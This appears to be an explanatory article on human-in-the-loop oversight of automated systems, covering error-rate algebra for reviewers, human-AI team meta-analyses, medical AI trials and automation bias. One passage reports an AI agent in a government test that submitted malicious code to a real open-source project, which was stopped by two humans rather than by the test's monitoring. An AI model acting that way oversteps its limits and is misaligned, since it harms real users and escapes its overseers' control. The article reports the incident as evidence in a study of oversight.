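# Human judgement as a safety principle for automated systems, and the alternatives to human-in-the-loop oversight

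## What does it mean to ground an automated system in human judgement?

Human oversight of automated systems means giving people the power to direct, check or overrule what software does. It ranges from a doctor reading an AI system's diagnosis before acting on it to a naval crew switching an air-defence gun into automatic mode. Public bodies and companies use software to help decide who receives welfare payments, who gets a job interview and who can borrow money. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) now write and send things without anyone reading them first. The usual answer to worries about mistakes is to keep a person involved. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and developers often advertise a "human in the loop".

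Grounding an automated system in human judgement means treating it as safe if human judgement has authority over it and can correct it. The strongest form of this principle requires that people choose what the system is for and what counts as a good result, that someone competent sees its important outputs in time to stop or change them, and that a known person or office answers for what happens. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) cite four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024. The overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene effectively, and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. Sterz and colleagues hold that all four are necessary.

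### Three claims inside one principle

The principle combines three claims: the system's goals and standards come from people, people watch its actions and catch its errors, and people are accountable for its results. Policies tend to assert all three together, but each can be true of a system while the others are false.

A benefits office that pays housing support might use software to read each application and score it from 0 to 100, the estimated chance that the applicant qualifies. In one case, legislators and managers write the eligibility rule with care, but the office lets the software send out refusals that nobody reads, without reasons or a right of appeal. People set the standard for that system, but nobody checks it or answers for it. In a second case, the office buys a product whose scores copy the pattern of old decisions, so nobody chose the standard. A contractor's staff check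 the system well and spot most of the misread payslips, but a claimant cannot find out who handled the case or complain to anyone. In a third case, a director could sign for every outcome and apologise in public when things go wrong, although a vendor designed the score and no officer has time to open a file. That director is answerable for a system that nobody in the office controls, a position for which Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone".

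Real systems can also have human authorship without effective human checking. Saxton (2026) points out in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* that the US Navy's Phalanx gun, at sea since 1980, can search for, track and fire on incoming missiles with no human input at any stage. A sea-skimming missile leaves two or three seconds to react, so nobody could approve each shot. People decide when to switch the gun on and set the limits within which it may fire, but they don't check each case. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual chose to standardise school grades with an algorithm that drew on each school's past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Ofqual had an external advisory group but gave it no power to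 alter how the algorithm worked.

### In, on and over the loop

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop" describe people's role when the system runs. In the benefits office, a human in the loop is an officer who must approve or decide each application before the letter goes out. A human on the loop watches a screen while the software sends the letters by itself, and can stop or change one. A human over the loop is a manager who sets the score needed for an award, limits what the software may do alone, and studies the aggregate results each month, but handles no individual applications.

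Two officers who are both in the loop can have very different amounts of influence, which these labels don't capture. Chiodo and colleagues define the difference precisely using oracle machines, an idea from computability theory, the mathematical study of what procedures can compute. An oracle machine is an ordinary program that may pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question, and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. A question counts as "real" only if the program branches at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. Halting with no output does not count as an outcome.

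The definition yields three set-ups:

- In trivial monitoring the program asks no real questions. The officer can let a refusal letter go or block it, and nothing the officer thinks can alter what the letter would have contained.
- In endpoint action the program asks exactly one real question, at the end, and the answer is the output. The officer receives the file and the score and decides the award.
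- In involved interaction the program asks more than one real question, with no limit fixed in advance. The officer and the software go back and forth over income, household and hardship before either reaches a result.

An officer in the loop who must approve every letter may be doing no more than trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues think that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, since more of what the person knows enters the result and each question reveals a little of what the program is doing. Their argument concerns what the person and program could compute together. It does not assume that the person's answers are correct, and people have limits that oracles lack. A person can easily answer twenty yes-or-no questions but cannot feasibly choose once from the equivalent list of 2²⁰ options, more than a million, even though the two tasks are mathematically interchangeable.

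Approval is also only one of several points at which judgement can enter:

| Point of entry | What people do in the benefits office | What it affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the goal | Legislators and managers decide who should qualify and how to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful payments | Every application |
| Labelling training data | Staff mark old applications as rightly or wrongly decided, and developers train the software on those marks | Every application, less visibly |
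| Approving actions | An officer accepts or changes a decision before it takes effect | One application |
| Auditing results | Inspectors sample closed cases and compare refusal rates between groups | Past cases in bulk, and the next version of the rule |
| Hearing appeals | A tribunal hears a claimant who disputes the result | One application, and any rule that the ruling overturns |

The EDPS regards oversight during live operation as potentially the most consequential, because it is the last chance to intervene before an output does harm. That is right for the individual claimant, but across the whole office the choice of the score needed for an award probably matters more, because moving it by a few points can change more outcomes than one officer reviews in a year.

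### The case for human judgement

The best argument for the principle is that data alone can't determine a system's goal. The benefits office, for example, has to decide how sure it should be that an applicant qualifies before paying. Let p be the chance that the applicant qualifies, R the harm of refusing someone who does, and W the harm of paying someone who doesn't. Refusing has an expected harm of p × R and paying has an expected harm of (1 − p) × W, so the office should pay when p is greater than W / (W + R). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If refusing an eligible family is four times as bad as paying an ineligible one, the threshold falls to 20%, and an applicant with a 35% chance of qualifying should be paid. Past records can help estimate p, but they can't establish the right ratio of R to W. A model trained on old decisions might infer the ratio that officers used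 to apply, but not whether that ratio was right.

People also hold context that the system lacks. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists the strengths that lawmakers presumably have in mind when they put a person into a decision: tacit knowledge that is hard to turn into code, knowing when a rule should bend, and being able to apply a principle in a new setting. For example, a driver who has never seen a kangaroo will still steer around one. In the benefits office, this context matters most for files that fit no category. The EDPS recommends that software pass such files to a human operator, for example when income records conflict with what the applicant declared or when no document shows the applicant's hardship.

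A claimant can question an officer, too, and the officer can give reasons, although Crootof and colleagues note a lively dispute over how far such reasons are made up afterwards. They also acknowledge that people get tired and bored, hold prejudices and treat similar cases differently. They cite Eren and Mocan (2018), who found that juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences on average in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game.

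Finally, a person can refuse for a reason that no designer foresaw. Software can also halt, and language models decline some requests, but on conditions that their developers have tried to set in advance. The standard example of human refusal is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight the satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and within minutes it reported five. The alert carried the highest reliability rating. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm.

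Petrov had information that the satellite computers did not use. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said that radar operators had reported seeing no missiles, and that the clarity of the alert bothered him because he doubted that a signal could pass all 28 or 29 levels of checks under those conditions. The radar evidence was weak, because ground radar detects a missile only well after launch, but he knew the radar was more reliable than the satellites. "I had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was," he said in the Associated Press' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). A warning system cannot easily judge its own reliability from its own readings.

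The case is much weaker evidence that a duty officer makes a warning system safe. Petrov put his confidence at 50-50. Under the protocol, he was supposed to go by the computer readouts. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that any of his colleagues would have reported the alarm as genuine. If he was right, the safeguard would have failed with any of them on duty. How much depended on his decision is also disputed. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the Soviet leadership would have waited for radar confirmation before launching.

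The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a more recent refusal, in which a human maintainer would not approve malicious code that an AI agent had submitted to a real open-source software project. The agent, built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, submitted the code in July 2026 during a cybersecurity exercise run by the institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

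The maintainer had help from a bystander, whom Reuters (2026) identified as the computer science student Sinan Can Demir. Demir had posted a warning on the project's page, but the replies firmly disputed it, and he began to doubt himself. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him assess it, and held to his view. The maintainer rejected the code for security reasons.

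On the known facts, neither man's part would have met the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues without the other's.

Demir understood the problem and was willing to insist, but had no power to reject anything. The maintainer had that power and, as far as the published accounts show, used it only after the warning. Nobody at AISI was watching the agent's actions as they happened, and staff found the problem through a general security alert about data leaving a test machine. The people who stopped the code were outside the test and had no role in supervising the agent. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

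In Petrov's case, the Soviet computers reported something false. Here it is harder to say what knowledge the people had that the machine lacked. The agent had written the code, and nothing suggests that it lacked facts about what the code did. According to SC Media, it had wrongly inferred that getting into this project would help it complete the exercise. AISI could not yet say when, if ever, the agent had registered that it was acting on real people. Demir and the maintainer had an advantage partly because they knew the project was real and partly because they wanted to protect it.

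Both stories are famous because the person got it right. The press seldom profiles an officer who relays a false alarm or a maintainer who merges bad code. Two successes show that human refusal can work, but they are almost no evidence of how often it does.

### What the critics object to

The critics' first reply is that "in the loop" is too vague to be a safety claim. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) cite a typical definition, keeping human input in the decision process "at some level", and call it practically meaningless. Their title adapts "greenwashing" to describe a company that mentions a human to put its product in the best light but leaves out what the human can see or change.

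Wilson and colleagues trace part of the trouble with human-in-the-loop oversight to the metaphor. Early engineering diagrams of remotely operated machines showed a true control loop, in which readings flow from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machine, with a person somewhere on the circuit. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop only means keeping them informed, usually with no expectation that they will act. A benefits officer who receives a copy of every refusal is in the loop in this everyday sense but has no control over the decisions. Wilson and colleagues also say that deployed decision systems contain no loop, because outcomes do not routinely flow back to where the information came from. That seems too strong, since an office that changes its rule after an audit or a lost appeal is responding to outcomes, though slowly and through policy rather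 than the individual case.

Saxton, who has worked in defence technology, makes a similar complaint but accepts the phrase in machine learning, where people label data and correct a model's outputs within a defined workflow. Elsewhere, he proposes specifying who has the authority to decide, whether there is time to intervene, whether an override exists, and how tightly the system's operating limits are drawn. He points out that the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't use the phrase and instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", where what is appropriate depends on the context. Specifying these details removes the vagueness but doesn't show that the oversight works, since an office can describe its review procedure in full and still catch hardly any errors. Reviewers may accept whatever the machine proposes, a tendency known as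 automation bias.

A rival view holds that even good checking would not give people enough authority over AI. As the newsletter writer humanasusual puts it in *The Human-in-the-Loop Fallacy*, "Participation is not the same as authority." People could review AI outputs all day and still have little say over the goals, pace or incentives of the system that produces them. The essay argues that people should decide what technology is for, and that making them its quality control already concedes too much. It also warns that people who only evaluate ideas may lose the ability to originate them, because judgement grows through use.

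This is a persuasive defence of authorship, and it explains how people can review many decisions and still lose control of the system. It doesn't affect the claim about checking, because a country could keep firm democratic authority over its benefits software and still send out thousands of wrong letters. But authorship and checking are partly connected, since managers who don't know how often the software fails, or whom it fails, can hardly choose its goals well.

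### Two tests

Disputes about human oversight often stall because one side is talking about accuracy and the other about legitimacy. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a corrective role for the human, improving the system's decisions, from roles concerned with justifying a decision, respecting the dignity of the person it affects and establishing who is accountable. Human oversight therefore needs separate tests for accuracy and legitimacy.

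The error test is whether review reduces errors. It should measure the system and the reviewer together because, as Crootof and colleagues stress, adding a person to an automated process creates a new hybrid system with problems of its own. Suppose the benefits software gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong. An officer who corrects 20 of those has a catch rate of 40%. If the same officer also turns 30 correct decisions into wrong ones (false corrections), the office sends out 60 wrong letters, 10 more than it would have without the review.

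Review passes the answerability test if it keeps decisions answerable to people. Someone whose claim is refused should be able to learn who is responsible for the decision, get reasons relevant to their case, and reach someone with the authority to change it. An appeals tribunal can pass this test even if it hears too few cases to change the error rate. Reviewers who are very good at catching errors can still fail it if they are anonymous.

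## When does adding a human reviewer make decisions more accurate?

Whether review passes the error test depends on three rates: the share of cases that the system gets wrong (e), the reviewer's catch rate (d) and the share of correct outputs that the reviewer falsely corrects (f). The reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the system's errors, which leaves e(1 − d) of all cases wrong. The reviewer also spoils a share f of the 1 − e cases that the system got right. The error rate after review is therefore:

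e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if this total is smaller than e, which simplifies to:

e·d > (1 − e)·f

The left side is the errors removed and the right side is the errors added. An error counts as caught only if the final answer is right. If a case has many possible answers, a reviewer may notice a mistake but replace it with a different one, which doesn't count as a catch.

### Why a better system needs a better reviewer

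Suppose a reviewer catches half of all errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs (d = 50%, f = 2%). If the system gets 20% of cases wrong, 1,000 cases contain 200 errors. The reviewer fixes 100 of them and spoils 16 of the 800 correct outputs, so the error rate falls from 20% to 11.6%. If the system gets only 2% wrong, the same reviewer fixes 10 of the 20 errors but spoils about 20 of the 980 correct outputs, so the error rate rises from 2% to 2.96%.

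The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the number of correct outputs they could spoil for each error they could catch is different. Rearranging the condition shows that d/f must be larger than (1 − e)/e, which is 4 when the system errs 20% of the time, 49 when it errs 2% of the time, and 999 when it errs once in 1,000 cases. This reviewer breaks even when the system's error rate is about 3.8%.

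| System's error rate | Error rate after review (d = 50%, f = 2%) | False-correction rate that review must stay below (d = 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 11.6% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 2.96% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.05% | 0.05% |

In the last row, the reviewer causes nearly all the errors. Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would improve that system only if they spoiled fewer than one correct output in 1,000.

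The calculation also favours the reviewer, because it holds d and f fixed while the system improves. Developers tend to fix the obvious failures first, so the remaining errors may be harder to spot, and reviewers who rarely see an error may look less carefully. To know whether review makes its decisions more accurate, an organisation has to measure d and f separately, because a count of overrides combines catches with false corrections.

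### When a rare disaster justifies review

The break-even condition treats all errors as equally bad. Let M be the cost of an error that gets through, C the cost of a false correction, and k the cost of reviewing one case. Review is then worth having when:

e·d·M > (1 − e)·f·C + k

For the system that errs 2% of the time, and ignoring k, the reviewer above is worth having if a missed error does at least about twice as much harm as a false correction. For rarer errors the ratio has to be much larger. Suppose that software controls a chemical plant and that one command in 10,000 would cause an explosion. Over 10,000 commands, the reviewer prevents half an explosion on average and wrongly blocks about 200 sound commands, so wrong decisions rise from one to about 200. But if each wrongly blocked command loses an hour of production, the review is still worthwhile if an explosion would do more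 harm than losing 400 hours of production, or about 17 days, as it surely would.

This argument works only if false corrections do little harm, which depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. A mistaken reviewer who can only pause a command causes a delay, but one who can replace it with another command might cause the explosion. Also, d here is the catch rate for dangerous commands specifically, which is hard to learn from experience because the plant would have to run a million commands to produce about a hundred dangerous ones.

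### What happened when researchers measured it

Sele and Chugunova tested this kind of override in an experiment, which they summarise in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. In autumn 2021 they asked 292 students at the technical university ETH Zurich to predict how well other people had done in a maths test, given short personal profiles. The students could take an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The two estimates were almost identical, and the students knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

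Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate as it stood. Letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall, although the drop was not statistically significant when the advice came from the model. More worryingly, the students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors, and tended to make smaller changes when they did. Sele and Chugunova describe the result as a trade-off between uptake and accuracy. An office whose staff would otherwise ignore a good model might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy from their adjustments to get them to use it.

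*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the most cited evidence across many tasks. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Results are given in Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores, so that tasks with different units can be compared. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but much better than people alone (g = +0.64).

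Both numbers are averages over the same experiments, and supporters and opponents of human oversight can each cite one. Which one matters depends on the realistic alternative. If the law or public opinion rules out full automation, it is reasonable to compare people using AI with people working alone, and AI help looks very good. Testing the claim that a system is safe because a person oversees it requires comparing the person and system together with the system running by itself.

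The average also combines two opposite results. When people working alone were more accurate than the AI alone, the combination outperformed both (g = +0.46), but when the AI alone was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so this is close to a test of a human in the loop.

One of the experiments in the review, by Cabrera and colleagues, makes the split easier to understand. They used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds:

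| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, so the difference must come from d and f. With the birds, errors fell by 17 points, so people fixed at least 63% of the AI's mistakes (17 out of 27). With the hotel reviews, errors rose by 4 points, so people spoiled at least 5% of the AI's correct answers and spoiled more answers than they fixed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, but their data don't test this hypothesis directly.

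The effect also differed significantly between two types of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the human-AI combination performed worse (g = −0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = +0.19) but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

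### How far the meta-analysis reaches

The studies are old by AI standards, and most of them tested systems that classify or predict rather than generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, points out that the overall loss disappears when the analysis covers only studies from 2022 and 2023. According to the preprint version, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, about 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks and only about 10% from creation tasks, so the review is more informative about approving benefit claims than about writing reports. The review also leaves out work that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, because there would be no solo score to compare.

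The same researchers have since dealt with the first problem in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI. Its October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) and again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, since few of the experiments tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The original finding therefore doesn't seem to be due to the use of older AI. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but other features of those studies could explain this, so the researchers treat it as a lead for future experiments.

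A stronger challenge concerns the design of these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and did not tell them whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. The average g was +0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 in the rest, though neither average was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when people saw the AI's explanations, with a g of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

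If Berger and colleagues are right, the experiments underestimate how well reviewers could do with training, though perhaps not how well they do now. An officer who approves a refusal often never learns whether it was correct, much like the participants who received no feedback.

### Errors that do not coincide

A person can improve the decisions of a more accurate system if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the system is wrong in 20% of cases and the person in 30%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 6% of cases (0.2 × 0.3), and someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 94% of the time. If the person is wrong in every case where the system is wrong, both are wrong in 20% of cases and the person can't correct any of the system's errors. Their average accuracies therefore aren't enough to determine whether the two together can be more accurate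 than either alone. That also depends on how often their errors overlap and whether anyone can tell who is right when they disagree.

The best evidence that humans and AI models make different errors comes from medicine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had entered on an online platform for 2,133 written cases. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

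Four of the five models beat the average physician. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. But in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed, an individual physician had listed the correct diagnosis, most often in first place. Adding one physician's list to a model's improved the results for all five models.

In this study, a formula combined lists of diagnoses that physicians and models had made separately, and no physician reviewed a model's answer. The formula gave each diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, and weighted each source by its past accuracy. With equal weights, if a physician lists A and then B, and a model lists B and then C, B wins with 1.5 points against 1 for A and 0.5 for C. The rule favours correct diagnoses because sources that are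 right name the same disorder, while errors are spread across tens of thousands of possible disorders. When both sources were wrong, two models were more likely to name the same disorder than a model and a physician were.

A benefits decision doesn't have that advantage, because it has only two possible answers, award or refuse, so any two wrong answers agree. Pooling also avoids the reviewer's difficulty in deciding whether to give up an opinion. Berger and colleagues note that researchers often find complementarity when they combine independent judgements by formula, but that results are much less reliable when a person sees the AI's output and then decides.

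Zöller and colleagues add that the gains they found are probably an upper limit for real clinics. An editorial board had chosen the cases partly for their teaching value, so routine ones were probably underrepresented. The study also did not examine whether patients would have received better treatment. Its models are several generations old, and newer ones presumably miss fewer of the diagnoses that physicians supplied.

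### Choosing between automating and assisting

Most systems are nearly always right about some cases and close to guessing about others, which a single error rate for the whole system doesn't show. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) develops a method for deciding which cases to automate and which people should decide with the AI's help.

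One method starts with an AI that gives each statement a calibrated probability x of being true, so that statements marked 70% are true 70% of the time. If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The next step is to measure V(x), the probability that a person who sees x gives the right answer. The person should decide when V(x) is higher than max(x, 1 − x), and the AI should decide when it is lower. V(x) already reflects people's biases and effort, so the designer doesn't need a theory of how people think. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability, not on the wording or the type of AI behind it.

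In the first stage of a 2024 fact-checking experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, had a link to a Google search, and earned 35 cents for each right answer. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, clearly better than chance. But when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed the AI. At 24%, for example, calling the statement false would be right 76% of the time, and people were right about 73% of the time. A person who weighed the AI's estimate and their own knowledge correctly could never do worse than the AI, but these participants trusted their own information too much.

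In the second stage, new participants worked under several arrangements:

| Who decided | Share of statements judged correctly |
| --- | --- |
| People, without seeing the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's estimate every time | 72.3% |
| The AI, every time | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people without its estimate otherwise | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people with its estimate otherwise | 74.9% |

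Having a person make every decision gave slightly worse results than letting the AI decide alone. Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than either approach. Once the cases were divided, showing people the AI's estimate added almost nothing, so the gain came from routing the right cases to people.

Agarwal and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and let it search the web. They reused their measurements of how people respond to a given probability instead of running a new experiment, so these results are predictions. The newer AI alone is right 86.4% of the time. Accuracy falls to 83.0% when people decide every case after seeing the AI's estimate, and reaches 86.7% under the best division of cases. That division gives people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and their contribution to accuracy drops from 2.3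 percentage points to 0.4.

The participants were members of the public checking politically neutral statements, and specialists might contribute more. Agarwal and colleagues also checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or unclear in 12 of them. The AI's true accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, which would leave people even less to correct.

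### Could doctors make medical AI worse?

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors applied this reasoning to doctors in the medical journal JAMA. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, claims that AI already rivals or beats licensed physicians at five mental tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving while physicians who rely on it get less practice. They then argue that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so a physician who is there to correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

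*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of the subset they worked on. For its claim about oversight, the article relies mainly on the 2024 meta-analysis and on people's reluctance to follow algorithms. It also mentions chess, in which computers overtook unaided people and then, by 2017, the best teams of people and computers. It predicts that AI will be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Two of the article's four writers have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

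The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "as it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," and he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He may be right about what patients want, but that doesn't answer the claim about accuracy.

Direct comparisons mostly favour Emanuel and his co-authors. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, includes three randomised studies that tested all three arrangements:

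| Study and measure | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues, 2024: diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025: treatment and management score | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025: correct diagnosis in the top ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The AI alone scored highest in each study, though its lead in the second was negligible. The 2024 trial had 50 physicians and only six written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the AI scored 16 points higher than physicians with conventional resources (confidence interval 2 to 30). According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a wider review of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinician-AI teams outperformed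 both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

However, these trials tested AI as an adviser. The physicians worked through a case with a model available to consult, and could ignore it or ask it the wrong question. A physician supervising an autonomous system would start from its finished answer and step in occasionally. The trials didn't measure d or f for that job, so they don't show that a physician with a veto would make the AI's decisions less accurate.

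The Max Planck study is a counterexample to the general rule in the essay. Most of its models were better than the average physician, yet adding a physician improved every one of them. An AI that is better on average is therefore not necessarily better alone. The combined evidence supports the narrower claim that a better AI tends to lose accuracy when a person makes the final decision on every case. Chess is a weak guide to other fields because both players see the whole board, while a patient's record may leave out something that the doctor can see or ask about.

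Average accuracy also ignores how serious each error is. The *Nature Medicine* supplement describes NOHARM, a test that gave 31 language models 100 real requests from family doctors for specialist advice. Depending on the model, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. To improve on the worst model, a physician who blocks dangerous treatments needs a catch rate only about three and a half times their false-correction rate, or less if an unnecessary block only leads to a phone call. The better models will be much harder to improve because their dangerous recommendations are rarer.

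In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the essay, Ranji objects that doing well on one step of care, such as naming a diagnosis, doesn't guarantee healthier patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The trial gave AI to clinicians and didn't test AI alone, so it doesn't show whether AI does better with or without a clinician, but it is a reason not to rely on scores for single steps of care.

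The essay's prediction could well come true for some tasks, since the fact-checking results show how quickly a person's contribution can shrink as models improve. To settle the question for medicine, a trial would have to randomly assign real patients to AI alone or to AI with a physician's veto, record whether each override fixed an error or introduced one, and follow the patients' health. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and that current rules on liability, regulation and payment limit the testing of AI alone in live care.

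## Why do reviewers approve errors they could have caught?

The catch rate partly reflects what a reviewer knows. An officer who has never learned how the housing rules treat student income will miss an error about it, however carefully they read the file. But reviewers also approve errors that they would have avoided if they had decided the case alone. Researchers have proposed several causes, and each should leave different evidence:

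| Cause | What happens in the benefits office | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation bias | The officer accepts a refusal because software produced it | Reviewers accept the same wrong answer more often when they believe a machine gave it |
| Anchoring | The suggested award pulls the officer's own estimate towards it | Answers shift towards the suggestion whoever made it |
| Fading vigilance | After hundreds of correct letters, the officer stops reading closely | The catch rate falls as errors become rarer or the shift goes on |
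| Time pressure | The officer has two minutes for a file that needs ten | The catch rate rises when reviewers get more time |
| Cost of overruling | An override needs a written justification and an approval needs one click | Overrides rise when both choices carry the same effort and blame |
| Loss of skill | After years of reviewing, the officer can no longer work out an award unaided | Unaided accuracy falls among people who use the software but not among similar people who don't |

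An office's approval records can't separate these causes, because the officer approves the letter in every row. Experiments can sometimes separate them by changing one condition and holding the others fixed.

### Physicians who received planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could use their usual references and, if they wished, recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged. The other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of physicians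 in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors.

Three other physicians, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Since only half of the flawed group's cases contained errors, the errors probably lowered scores on those cases by nearer 28 points.

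Zwaan and co-authors object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. The design supports their objection, because both groups used the same AI and the trial compares right advice with wrong advice. A mistaken colleague or textbook might have lowered the physicians' scores just as much. The trial also had no group working without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from the errors. The trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, lists fatigue, reduced vigilance and diffusion of responsibility as possible reasons for over-reliance, but comparing two sets of advice can't distinguish between them.

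*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found an even larger drop among radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience reduced the loss from about 60 points to 37. Zwaan and co-authors' objection applies here too, because every suggestion was labelled as coming from AI.

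### One wrong mark, two labels

Separating automation bias from anchoring requires keeping the error the same and changing only who is said to have made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had.

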